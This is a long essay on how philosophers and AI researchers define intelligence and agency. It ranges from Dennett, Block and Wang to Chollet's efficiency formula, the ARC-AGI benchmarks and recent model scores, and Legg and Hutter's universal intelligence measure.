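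Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, goes further and holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity really is a believer. With people, animals and chess computers, the strategy gives us predictions that we could not practically get in any other way. Dennett uses this difference to answer the objection that his view would count everything as a believer, even a lectern. We could say that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but he replies that we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit.

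But perhaps that only reflects our limitations. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so clever that they could predict people from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. Dennett replies that they would still miss a pattern. They might predict every finger movement of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares without noticing that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it, so whether the stance works is an objective matter, even though we are free not to adopt it.

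Dennett thus agrees with McCarthy that the thermostat counts, though barely, and with Searle that the observer does not simply decide what counts. I doubt this would satisfy Searle, because he wants something inside the system that makes it a mind, and Dennett offers only a pattern in its behaviour.

Dennett also considers a system's internal states. If a thermostat's control mechanism were connected to a water tank or a train, it would regulate the water level or the speed just as well, so little about it ties its states to heat. Suppose the thermostat also had an eye that could spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition would leave fewer other jobs that the same device could do, and make it more reasonable to say that its states are about the room it heats. Dennett sees no point at which real representation suddenly begins. By this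 measure, Deep Blue is closer to the thermostat than its skill suggests, because its states would serve equally well in any contest with the same rules, whether the pieces were wooden or live horses.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter test that he calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Their shared goal unites them. In a thermostat, one mechanism covers every case, so mentioning a goal adds nothing. Deep Blue is harder to classify because its good moves have little in common physically, but one search procedure produces them all. Whether it passes the test depends on whether that procedure counts as a single mechanism.

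### Calculating whether something is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer sees what goes into a system and what it does, and considers two kinds of description. A device follows a rule that links its inputs directly to its outputs. An agent has a goal and usually does whatever best achieves it. (This is narrower than the sense in which Legg and Hutter call anything that chooses actions an agent.) The observer starts by treating the two as equally likely, then works out how probable the observed behaviour was under each. If *A* is the probability given the agent descriptions and *D* the probability given the device descriptions, Bayes' rule gives

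P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle can move up, down, left or right. The following example is simpler than those in the paper but uses the same formulas. The triangle starts facing right and takes ten steps along a staircase-shaped corridor: two right, two up, two right, two up, two right. The magenta balloon is further along the corridor, and the other three are behind the starting point.

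1. **Agent.** Suppose the goal is the magenta balloon. Nobody knows how reliably this agent picks the best move, so the calculation averages over every level of reliability from never to always. All ten moves were the best ones, and the average probability of that is 1/11. Magenta is only one of four equally likely goals, and the other three make these moves extremely improbable, so *A* is about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44.
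2. **Device.** The device looks only at what is directly ahead and which way it last moved. In each such situation, the probability of a move is the number of times the device has made it there before plus one, divided by the number of previous visits plus four. A move therefore has a probability of 1/4 on the first visit and, if the device keeps repeating it, 2/5 on the second, 3/6 on the third and 4/7 on the fourth. The corridor produces one situation four times and three others twice each, and the triangle always does the same thing in each. Multiplying gives *D* = 1/35 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/35,000.
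3. **Comparison.** P(agent) is about 0.999.

If the magenta balloon is also behind the starting point and the triangle makes the same ten moves, *D* is still 1/35,000. But every move is now a mistake for every goal, so *A* falls to about 1/650,000 and P(agent) to 5%. P(agent) falls only because no goal on the observer's list now makes sense of the triangle's route.

The choice of list also affects one of the paper's results. A triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall is classified as a device, though Orseau and colleagues admit that one might say it wants to avoid walls. The calculation could not include that goal because the only goals on the list were the four balloons.

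The other results mostly match intuition. The calculation gives odds of about 940 to 1 that a triangle going straight to the magenta balloon is an agent, while one that runs in circles for 25 steps is almost certainly a device. A triangle that takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do, still counts as an agent. One that heads for one balloon and then turns towards another counts as an agent only if the calculation allows for changes of goal. A triangle that moves at random for 100 steps has a 92% probability of being a device, but only because the device descriptions predict its movements slightly less badly than the agent descriptions do.

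The thermostat is a borderline case, "on a knife edge" in the paper's phrase, because its mechanical description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as its goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". One network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, picks moves by reacting to the board without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. By the same reasoning, Deep Blue is clearly an agent.

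Agents are harder to distinguish from devices if the observer counts every possible program as a device. "Work out the quickest way to the balloon and go there" is also a program, so describing an agent as a device need only add the length of the planning part. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by penalising programs that take a long time to run.

None of this measures intelligence, because a triangle that can only reach a balloon is as much an agent as a person who walks to one.

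### Block's stored conversations

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes a different argument against definitions of intelligence based on behaviour. It starts with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because human judges can be gullible, Block offers his opponents a better definition of intelligence, the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He then describes a machine that meets this definition but, he says, has the intelligence of a toaster.

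The test lasts an hour, which limits how many sentences can be typed, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Imagine that a large team of programmers writes down every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine never works anything out, and the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

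Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He makes the same point with a chess example, in which Jones seems to play brilliantly against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves against the other. Deep Blue took its early moves from a book of openings that grandmasters had prepared, but it calculated most of the rest, including replies to positions that nobody had seen before.

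One objection is that Block's machine could not exist. Block considers an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations to store, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence. Another objection is that a judge who could keep talking indefinitely would eventually exhaust the stored conversations, but Block answers that people cannot keep talking forever either.

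Block's reply about size works against someone who says that intelligence simply means sensible conversation. It is weaker against a definition meant, in Carnap's spirit, as a useful replacement for a vague concept, because a useful concept need not classify impossible objects correctly. Block considers this defence and replies that nobody had given any reason to expect such a definition to be fruitful. That may have been fair in 1981, but researchers have since used behavioural tests to compare a great many real systems. In our universe, a system that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour must be doing something much cleverer than looking up replies, and even a very large language model is far too small to be Block's machine.

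The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion in the amount of searching. Someone could therefore define intelligence as giving sensible replies without such an explosion. Block replies that this concedes his point, since the definition now refers to what happens inside the system. He also offers a counterexample that might avoid the explosion, a computer that works out your replies by simulating every particle in your body. He thinks this computer would not be intelligent either, but that is much harder to accept, because unlike the stored conversations, it would produce replies that nobody had thought of and, if the simulation continued, would learn whatever you would have learned.

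*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that we can tell Block's machine isn't intelligent from how it uses language, not from its inner process. If this is right, his example does not refute behavioural definitions of intelligence.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not how clever something is, so he is asking whether there is a mind behind the conversation. Legg and Hutter instead define intelligence in terms of success across many environments. A reader can accept their definition as a measure of ability without supposing that everything with a high score thinks.

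### The space of possible minds

Another approach is to study the whole range of possible minds, including those of animals and machines, instead of looking for one line between things with minds and things without. *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (Sloman, 1984) proposed this, asking which abilities each mind has and what sort of design produces them. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," Sloman wrote (quoted in Ball, *The Book of Minds*, 2022). He does not expect a gradual progression from simple minds to complex ones. Different designs suit different circumstances, much as species do, and a small change in design can make a large difference to what a system can do.

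Sloman's account allows for minds that are not very intelligent. *Can we design a mind* (Sloman, 2002) lists human toddlers, squirrels, termites and fleas among the minds that evolution has produced, and describes them all as information-processing machines. On this view, a flea that can find a host, feed and breed has a mind, but it would not count as intelligent under a restrictive definition.

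Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats the space of minds more abstractly by equating minds with software. He argues that there are infinitely many minds and proposes a new field, "intellectology", to study them. The number has no limit because one can always make a new mind by giving an existing one another fact to remember. But even if every mind is a program, some programs may not be minds. Block's machine would be a poor candidate for a mind, although it can hold a conversation.

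The philosopher Luciano Floridi denies that AI is intelligent at all. In a 2023 article, *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, he argues that AI succeeds by separating the ability to complete a task from any need to be intelligent while doing it. Similarly, a dishwasher cleans plates without doing what a person at a sink does, and it works because engineers built a box to suit it. Floridi considers an AI system a new kind of agent that can interact with its surroundings, act without direct control and adjust its behaviour without understanding anything.

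Floridi's view explains Deep Blue well, because chess is a closed world with fixed rules. It fits a current language model less well, because nobody builds a special environment for each request. Floridi can still say that the model does not understand what it is doing. A supporter of a restrictive definition could agree but call the model intelligent because of the range of problems it can solve.

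### Can it be harmed?

Something has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, so that we can wrong it and not just its owner. Many philosophers think this requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On that view, neither intelligence nor cognition determines whether something has moral standing. A newborn baby can solve very few problems but can certainly suffer. Hardly anyone thinks IBM wronged the chess computer Deep Blue by retiring it. When Dennett recommended treating chess computers as if they had beliefs and desires, he added that we can do so without considering whether they are conscious or belong to the moral community.

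In Lyon's account of basal cognition, sugar has a positive value for *E. coli*, but that also leaves open whether anything feels good or bad to the cell. Intelligence and consciousness might still be connected. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) asks how consciousness is distributed across possible minds, and whether a sufficiently intelligent system would have to be conscious. If so, a high enough intelligence score would be evidence of moral standing, though a low score would not be evidence against it.

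Some philosophers think agency matters morally even without feeling. Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism pursues its own good, and that we can therefore wrong a tree by frustrating that pursuit. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals* (2019), thinks a being with real preferences and plans could have moral standing even if it felt nothing. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, treats "robust agency" as a possible route to moral standing for AI systems, separate from consciousness. Robust agency here means pursuing goals through states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions, perhaps with the ability to reflect on them.

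Anyone who takes this view needs a stricter definition of agency than predictive success. The triangle in the grid passes Orseau and colleagues' test with odds of hundreds to one, but nobody would think it wrong to move its balloon.

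## Why reserve the word for systems that can solve many kinds of problem?

Many people hesitate to call Deep Blue intelligent, because it could beat Kasparov at chess but could not play draughts. Supporters of restrictive definitions think these people are right to hesitate, because a system shows intelligence in how it handles problems nobody prepared it for.

### From Descartes to Newell and Simon

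The idea is much older than computers. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the philosopher René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a real person from a machine that looked and moved like one. The first was conversation. A machine might utter words, or cry out when someone touched it, but could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. The second was range. A machine might do some things better than we do, such as keeping time, but it would fail at others. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does. He thought no machine could in practice have enough parts for everything that happens in life.

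A computer avoids this problem because the same parts can run any program. Newell and Simon therefore kept Descartes's standard and rejected his conclusion. In 1976 they proposed that a machine that manipulates symbols can produce "general intelligent action". In the passage that Wang quotes, this means action with the same scope as a person's, in which the system behaves in ways that suit its goals and the demands of its environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. The limits are important because people are not universal instruments either, and nobody can, for example, multiply two 100-digit numbers in their head in a second.

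Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s, could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but only after a person had described each problem in a form it could use. Wang counts it among several ambitious projects that failed to meet their stated goals. Most AI researchers then turned to more practical tasks.

### Wang: adapting with too little knowledge and time

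Wang doubts that anyone can define intelligence by listing the problems it solves. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it the ability to solve hard problems, but that doesn't specify which problems count. If every problem counts, AI is just another name for using computers, while limiting the list to problems that machines cannot yet solve means that each success removes one. The method also matters, because most people don't consider a program intelligent when it simply checks every possibility in turn, even though it can solve many problems perfectly that way.

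Wang instead defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Adaptation here means using past experience to deal with new situations. Knowledge and resources are insufficient when the system has limited memory and processing power, new tasks with time limits can arrive at any moment, and the system may not know enough to deal with them. In an emergency department, for example, patients arrive without warning, some have symptoms that match no textbook, and doctors must often act before test results come back.

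Wang's reasoning program, NARS, shows what the definition requires of a machine. It attaches two numbers to each belief, a frequency and a confidence. If nine of ten observed swans were white, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 9/10 and a confidence of 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91. After 100 swans, 90 of them white, the frequency is the same but the confidence is about 0.99. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always revise a belief.

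By this definition, Deep Blue had no intelligence. Its time was limited, but its engineers had supplied everything it needed to know about chess, it could do no other kind of task, and any improvement between games was their work. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* calls abilities like Deep Blue's skills, and reserves "intelligence" for the general capacity to acquire them. Everyday language does not separate the two because they usually go together in people, since a person who plays chess well has learned to do so and could have learned something else.

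Wang supports this with biologists' distinction between intelligence, which produces behaviour that an individual learns, and instinct, which produces behaviour that it inherits. The complexity of the behaviour doesn't matter. The inherited link that *E. coli* makes between lactose and maltose would be an instinct, while a slime mould that gets used to quinine would show a trace of intelligence. Under Wang's definition, it is therefore hard for a chess program to count as intelligent but fairly easy for a simple organism. The definition would also let us recognise intelligent aliens, because we could check whether they adapt to an environment that is new to them, even if they couldn't pass for human in conversation or do well at the things we are good at.

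Language models are harder to classify. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so in that sense it stops learning. But it can still adapt within a conversation, for example by following the rules of a game the user has just invented, and it can adapt for longer if the software around it preserves the notes it writes.

### Chollet: skill per unit of knowledge and experience

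Chollet (2019), an AI researcher then at Google, also separates intelligence from skill. Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data, so skill alone indicates little about the system that has it. A student who gets full marks after seeing the exam paper has the same problem. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking account of what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to go beyond that experience. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

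Intelligence = average over tasks of [ *w* × *θ* × Σ *p* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

- The average runs over a chosen scope of tasks. For human-like general intelligence, these would be the tasks that people can learn.
- *θ* is the level of skill the system must reach on a task, and *w* is how much the evaluator values reaching it.
- Σ means a sum over the possible courses of training that would bring the system up to that level, and *p* is the probability of each.
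- *P*, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system already had before training.
- *E*, for experience, is the amount of new, relevant information in the training, as a fraction of the whole solution. If the system fails to take something in and needs to see it again, it counts again.
- *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that someone would still have to supply after combining the system's starting knowledge with the best possible solution to the training examples.

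Chollet measures a solution by the length of the shortest program that carries it out. Suppose playing a card game well takes a program of 1,000 bits, there is only one course of training, and *w* × *θ* is 1. Ann has hardly ever played cards, while Ben has played a similar game for years. Both practise until they reach the required level.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand (*P*) | 100 bits, or 0.1 | 500 bits, or 0.5 |
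| New information from practice (*E*) | 300 bits, or 0.3 | 100 bits, or 0.1 |
| Left to work out (*GD*) | 600 bits, or 0.6 | 400 bits, or 0.4 |
| Score | 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 | 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.67 |

They play equally well, but Ann's score is more than twice Ben's because she started with less and worked out more. If she had remembered nothing from her first two rounds of practice and needed the same hands a third time, her *E* would have been 0.9 and her score 0.6, slightly below Ben's. Deep Blue had the whole solution from the start, so its *GD* and its score are both 0.

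The example also explains Chen's complaint that learning efficiency ranks children above adults. A child who reaches the same level as an adult with the same practice scores higher, because the child knew less at the start. But children usually need far more practice, which lowers their scores. A more awkward problem is that adults also know good ways to learn, such as trying the simplest explanation first. Most people would call that knowledge part of the adult's intelligence, but Chollet's formula puts it in the denominator, where it lowers the adult's score.

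*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) more broadly doubts that our sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Someone who follows Carnap can accept an imperfect match with the everyday notion. The more serious problem is that nobody can calculate these scores for real learners, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job, and nobody knows how much of a given solution a person already has in their head. A usable test has to control priors and experience in some other way.

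### Gignac and Szodorai: success at something new

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people. In the late 1970s, a student known as S.F. practised remembering strings of digits for about 230 hours, and went from seven digits to nearly 80. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could remember about six. He had learned to code the digits as running times, so his digit score was no longer a good measure of his memory in general.

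Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai apply this way of thinking to machines in *Defining intelligence* (2024). They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve novel goals using perception and cognition, and artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve such goals by computation. "Maximal" means that testers should look for the best a system can do, which may be better than its usual performance. "Novel" rules out goals the system has practised. Success after training on similar problems is valuable, but it is achievement or expertise rather than intelligence.

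They require only that the system solve a new problem, and unlike Chollet, they do not divide by priors and experience. This makes testing easier, but someone must still decide how new the problem has to be. A crossword nobody has seen before is new in one sense, though an experienced solver has met thousands like it.

In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence for artificial achievement and expertise was stronger than the evidence for artificial intelligence, partly because developers often trained systems on material similar to the tests. They called for a discipline of "AI metrics" that shares psychologists' concern for reliable, standardised measurement. They also tied *general* intelligence to a common factor behind performance on many different tests, which adds a claim about how abilities correlate.

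### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet turned his definition into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, typically two to six. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. For example, coloured blocks might fall as if pulled by gravity, or everything except the largest shape might disappear. The small number of examples and the change of rule from task to task limit the experience a solver can draw on. To limit the role of prior knowledge, Chollet used only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals.

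ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, with the same format but more complicated rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, instead consists of 135 simple games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to Chollet's definition, because its score depends on how many actions the player needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ten people played each game for the first time, and the AI is compared with the second-best of them. The score for a level is that person's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores (10/20)<sup>2</sup> = 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An AI that needs fewer actions than the person gets no extra credit. Only actions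 that change the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the rule behind a few grids | The same, with more complex rules | Work out and win an unexplained game |
| People | 64% on average on the public evaluation tasks | About 60% on average; at least two people solved each task | People solved every game |
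| Early models | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | Under 5% | Under 1% |
| GPT-6.2, late 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100%, or 70.3% with the shared software |

The 64% comes from *H-ARC*, a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues in which nearly every task was solved by at least one person. The GPT-6.2 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the 70.3%, which comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and about one year to do well on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026, four teams passed 85%, and the winner reached 91.25%.

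Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that one of their errors was mistaking a new game for a familiar one. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

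### Why one model got two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% as well as the 99.9%, and the difference comes from the software that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's shared software, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. With OpenAI's software, its hidden reasoning also carries over from one move to the next, and a long history is condensed so that the model can keep using it. The effect is largest when the model reasons only a little. At its "low" setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the shared software and 98.0% with OpenAI's.

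The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the higher number. A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* in effect answers this objection by saying that the changed settings better match how people really use the model and do not specifically target the test.

Chollet had already given a sensible rule for such cases during an argument over GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% with similar settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejects software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, provided the developer reports the settings and the cost. His definition explains the distinction, because software built for the benchmark adds to a system's priors, and the score then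 partly reflects the programmers' intelligence. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a game for which it had hand-made software and 0% on a game for which it had none.

By this rule, 99.9% is a fair score for Astra. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also play worse, and we would not judge that person's intelligence by the result. Gignac and Szodorai's emphasis on maximal capacity also supports the higher score. The 62.7% is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on the shared software in December, at 81.2%.

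### What a high score implies

Chollet predicted in spring 2026 that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within six months. With OpenAI's software, Astra at its highest setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best player, which the original scoring used. Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules, written in a shorthand it invented, and used them to plan. It learned more efficiently than people did, measured by experience within the task.

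The other terms in Chollet's formula are much less certain. Astra had learned from an enormous amount of text before it saw the games, and nobody knows how much of each solution it already had. A person also has decades of experience, so a high *P* distinguishes the two less clearly than one might think, but it does mean that we can't convert a score of 99.9% into a score on the formula. The formula also ignores computing power. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on the tests differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

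A small system can also do well on the earlier tests without being general. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model that the company's researchers trained from scratch on ARC data alone. It has 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and training it and generating the answers took just over four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, more than the average person, but only 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and it cannot do anything except grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 was meant to prevent this kind of specialised training from working, but evidently it did not do so well enough.

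A correct answer may also fail to show that the solver has learned a skill. Someone who understands that blocks fall to the bottom of a grid can also spot a mistake in another person's answer. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether ARC-AGI-1 solvers that have inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related applications.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. That seems right, but it concerns how far Astra's generality extends. A restrictive definition can no longer plausibly exclude Astra on the grounds that it only repeats what it has seen. The remaining grounds for excluding it are more specific, such as how long it retains what it learns or how it handles open-ended work.

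### Should success count for more?

A robot could adapt all its life, always short of time and knowledge, and still fail at everything it tried, so adapting may not be enough to make it intelligent. In a 2020 commentary on Wang's article, the AI researcher Matthew Crosby and the philosopher Henry Shevlin argue that success at tasks should count for more than Wang allows.

Wang can reply that success depends on opportunity as well as intelligence. A gifted child who never goes to school may be unable to read, while a pocket calculator does sums reliably. But if a system never acquires any skills, it is hard to tell whether it has the capacity to acquire them. Chollet's definition handles this better, because a system gets no credit for a task until it reaches the required level of skill. Legg and Hutter's measure puts the most weight on success, which it counts regardless of how the agent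 achieves it.

The better approach depends on what someone wants to know. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays should care how often it is right, and can ignore how it learned. But the software's record on old diseases is not enough to predict how well it will work on a new one.

### Does the field need one definition?

In another commentary on Wang's article, the computer scientist Peter Stone sees no need for a single definition. He had earlier chaired a Stanford study panel whose 2016 report suggested that the lack of a precise, universally accepted definition had probably helped AI grow. The panel took a broad view in which a calculator differs from a human brain in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind.

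Wang agrees that research can proceed without a consensus, but he is concerned that different definitions set different goals, and that a project that pursues several at once will run into conflicts. For example, a program meant to imitate human behaviour should be slow at arithmetic, which would be a flaw in one meant to give useful answers. He does not think projects with different definitions are working towards the same goal, or that their results will eventually fit together.

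Wang's argument shows that each team should know its aim, which is compatible with Stone's view that the field as a whole can have many aims. It gives no reason why a team that adopts Wang's definition should have sole use of the word "intelligence".

### Do people keep moving the standard?

People often complain that a task stops counting as intelligent as soon as a machine masters it. Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* popularised a joke version: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Chess is the usual example. In 1958, Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. After Deep Blue won, many people decided that chess was only calculation.

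Chollet answers that this confuses the process of intelligence with its products. We can infer that a person who plays chess well has a general ability to learn, because people have no other way to become good at it. It was natural to expect the same of machines, but the inference fails for a program built to play chess, because the general ability belonged to the engineers who built it. On this account, the standard for intelligence was always generality, as it was for Descartes, and people were wrong only about which tasks required it.

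That answer is convincing for chess but less so for language models. Descartes's first test was whether a machine could reply sensibly to anything people said to it, and current models can. Nobody designed them separately for each subject, so their engineers' intelligence does not explain their range the way it explains Deep Blue's chess. Someone who accepted generality as the standard in 1997 and now also requires something else, such as continual learning, may have a good reason, but they have changed the standard.

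ARC Prize has partly protected itself from this complaint. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it has been open about replacing each test once models master it. According to Faisal, the next version, planned for early 2027, will require solvers to create new ideas. Until now, the series has aimed to set tasks that ordinary people find easy but machines find hard. If most people cannot pass the new test, a machine's failure will not show that it lacks human intelligence.

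## Can one formula rank every system?

Chollet's measure needs someone to choose which tasks count. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) instead count every task a computer could simulate and combine the results into a single number. Their formula is the most exact graded definition of intelligence.

### Turning a sentence into a formula

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they give each part of that definition a mathematical meaning.

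The agent and its environment take turns. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the result of the toss is the observation, and the reward is $1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

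The rewards replace instructions. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog but can give it a biscuit when it gets the trick right. Legg and Hutter treat every agent the same way, so they don't have to assume that it understands language. One environment might reward winning a game and another might reward solving a puzzle, and the agent has to find out what brings rewards.

Success in an environment is the total reward the agent can expect there, written *V*, but which of two agents has the higher total can depend on when the rewards are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by including only environments whose rewards never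 add up to more than 1, which also keeps *V* between 0 and 1. Some of these environments give most of their reward early and others give it late, so both kinds of agent can do well in some of them.

The "wide range of environments" becomes every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58.

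Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a very low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion random digits usually have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so the weight is 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. The full formula is:

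Universal intelligence = sum over all environments of [ 2<sup>−*K*</sup> × *V* ]

An environment can be complex in this sense without being difficult. For example, an environment with intricate weather is complex, but it is very easy if the agent gets the full reward whatever it does.

Like Chollet's scores, these depend on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no finite set of tests can rule out every pattern. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes certain tests, someone could construct a sequence with a pattern that passed them all.

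### From random moves to AIXI

Legg and Hutter's formula gives a score to anything that receives and sends signals, including a thermostat. Block's machine, which replies from stored conversations, could score highly. Legg and Hutter accept this because the formula measures only performance.

However, someone has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the formula takes this boundary and the agent's goals as given, and so leaves out the processes that create them. For example, an early embryo that splits into twins starts as one agent and becomes two. They also think general intelligence begins with finding problems to solve. The formula is therefore less inclusive of living things than it appears.

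Legg and Hutter compare several agents to check that the ranking makes sense:

- A random agent cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. Legg and Hutter give it the lowest score of any agent that isn't actively trying to do badly.
- Deep Blue has a very high *V* at chess, but chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else.
- A simple table learner records how much reward has followed each action after each observation. It takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.
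- A table learner with a longer memory also takes its previous action into account. It can learn to alternate between "up" and "down" in an environment that pays only for changing.
- A learner that plans two steps ahead can also cope with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom pays a little each turn and climbing pays nothing, but sliding down on the next turn pays much more.
- AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

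Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to know the complexity of every environment. It also starts with no knowledge of the world, and Hibbard (2015) remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that you would not want to ride in a car it was driving.

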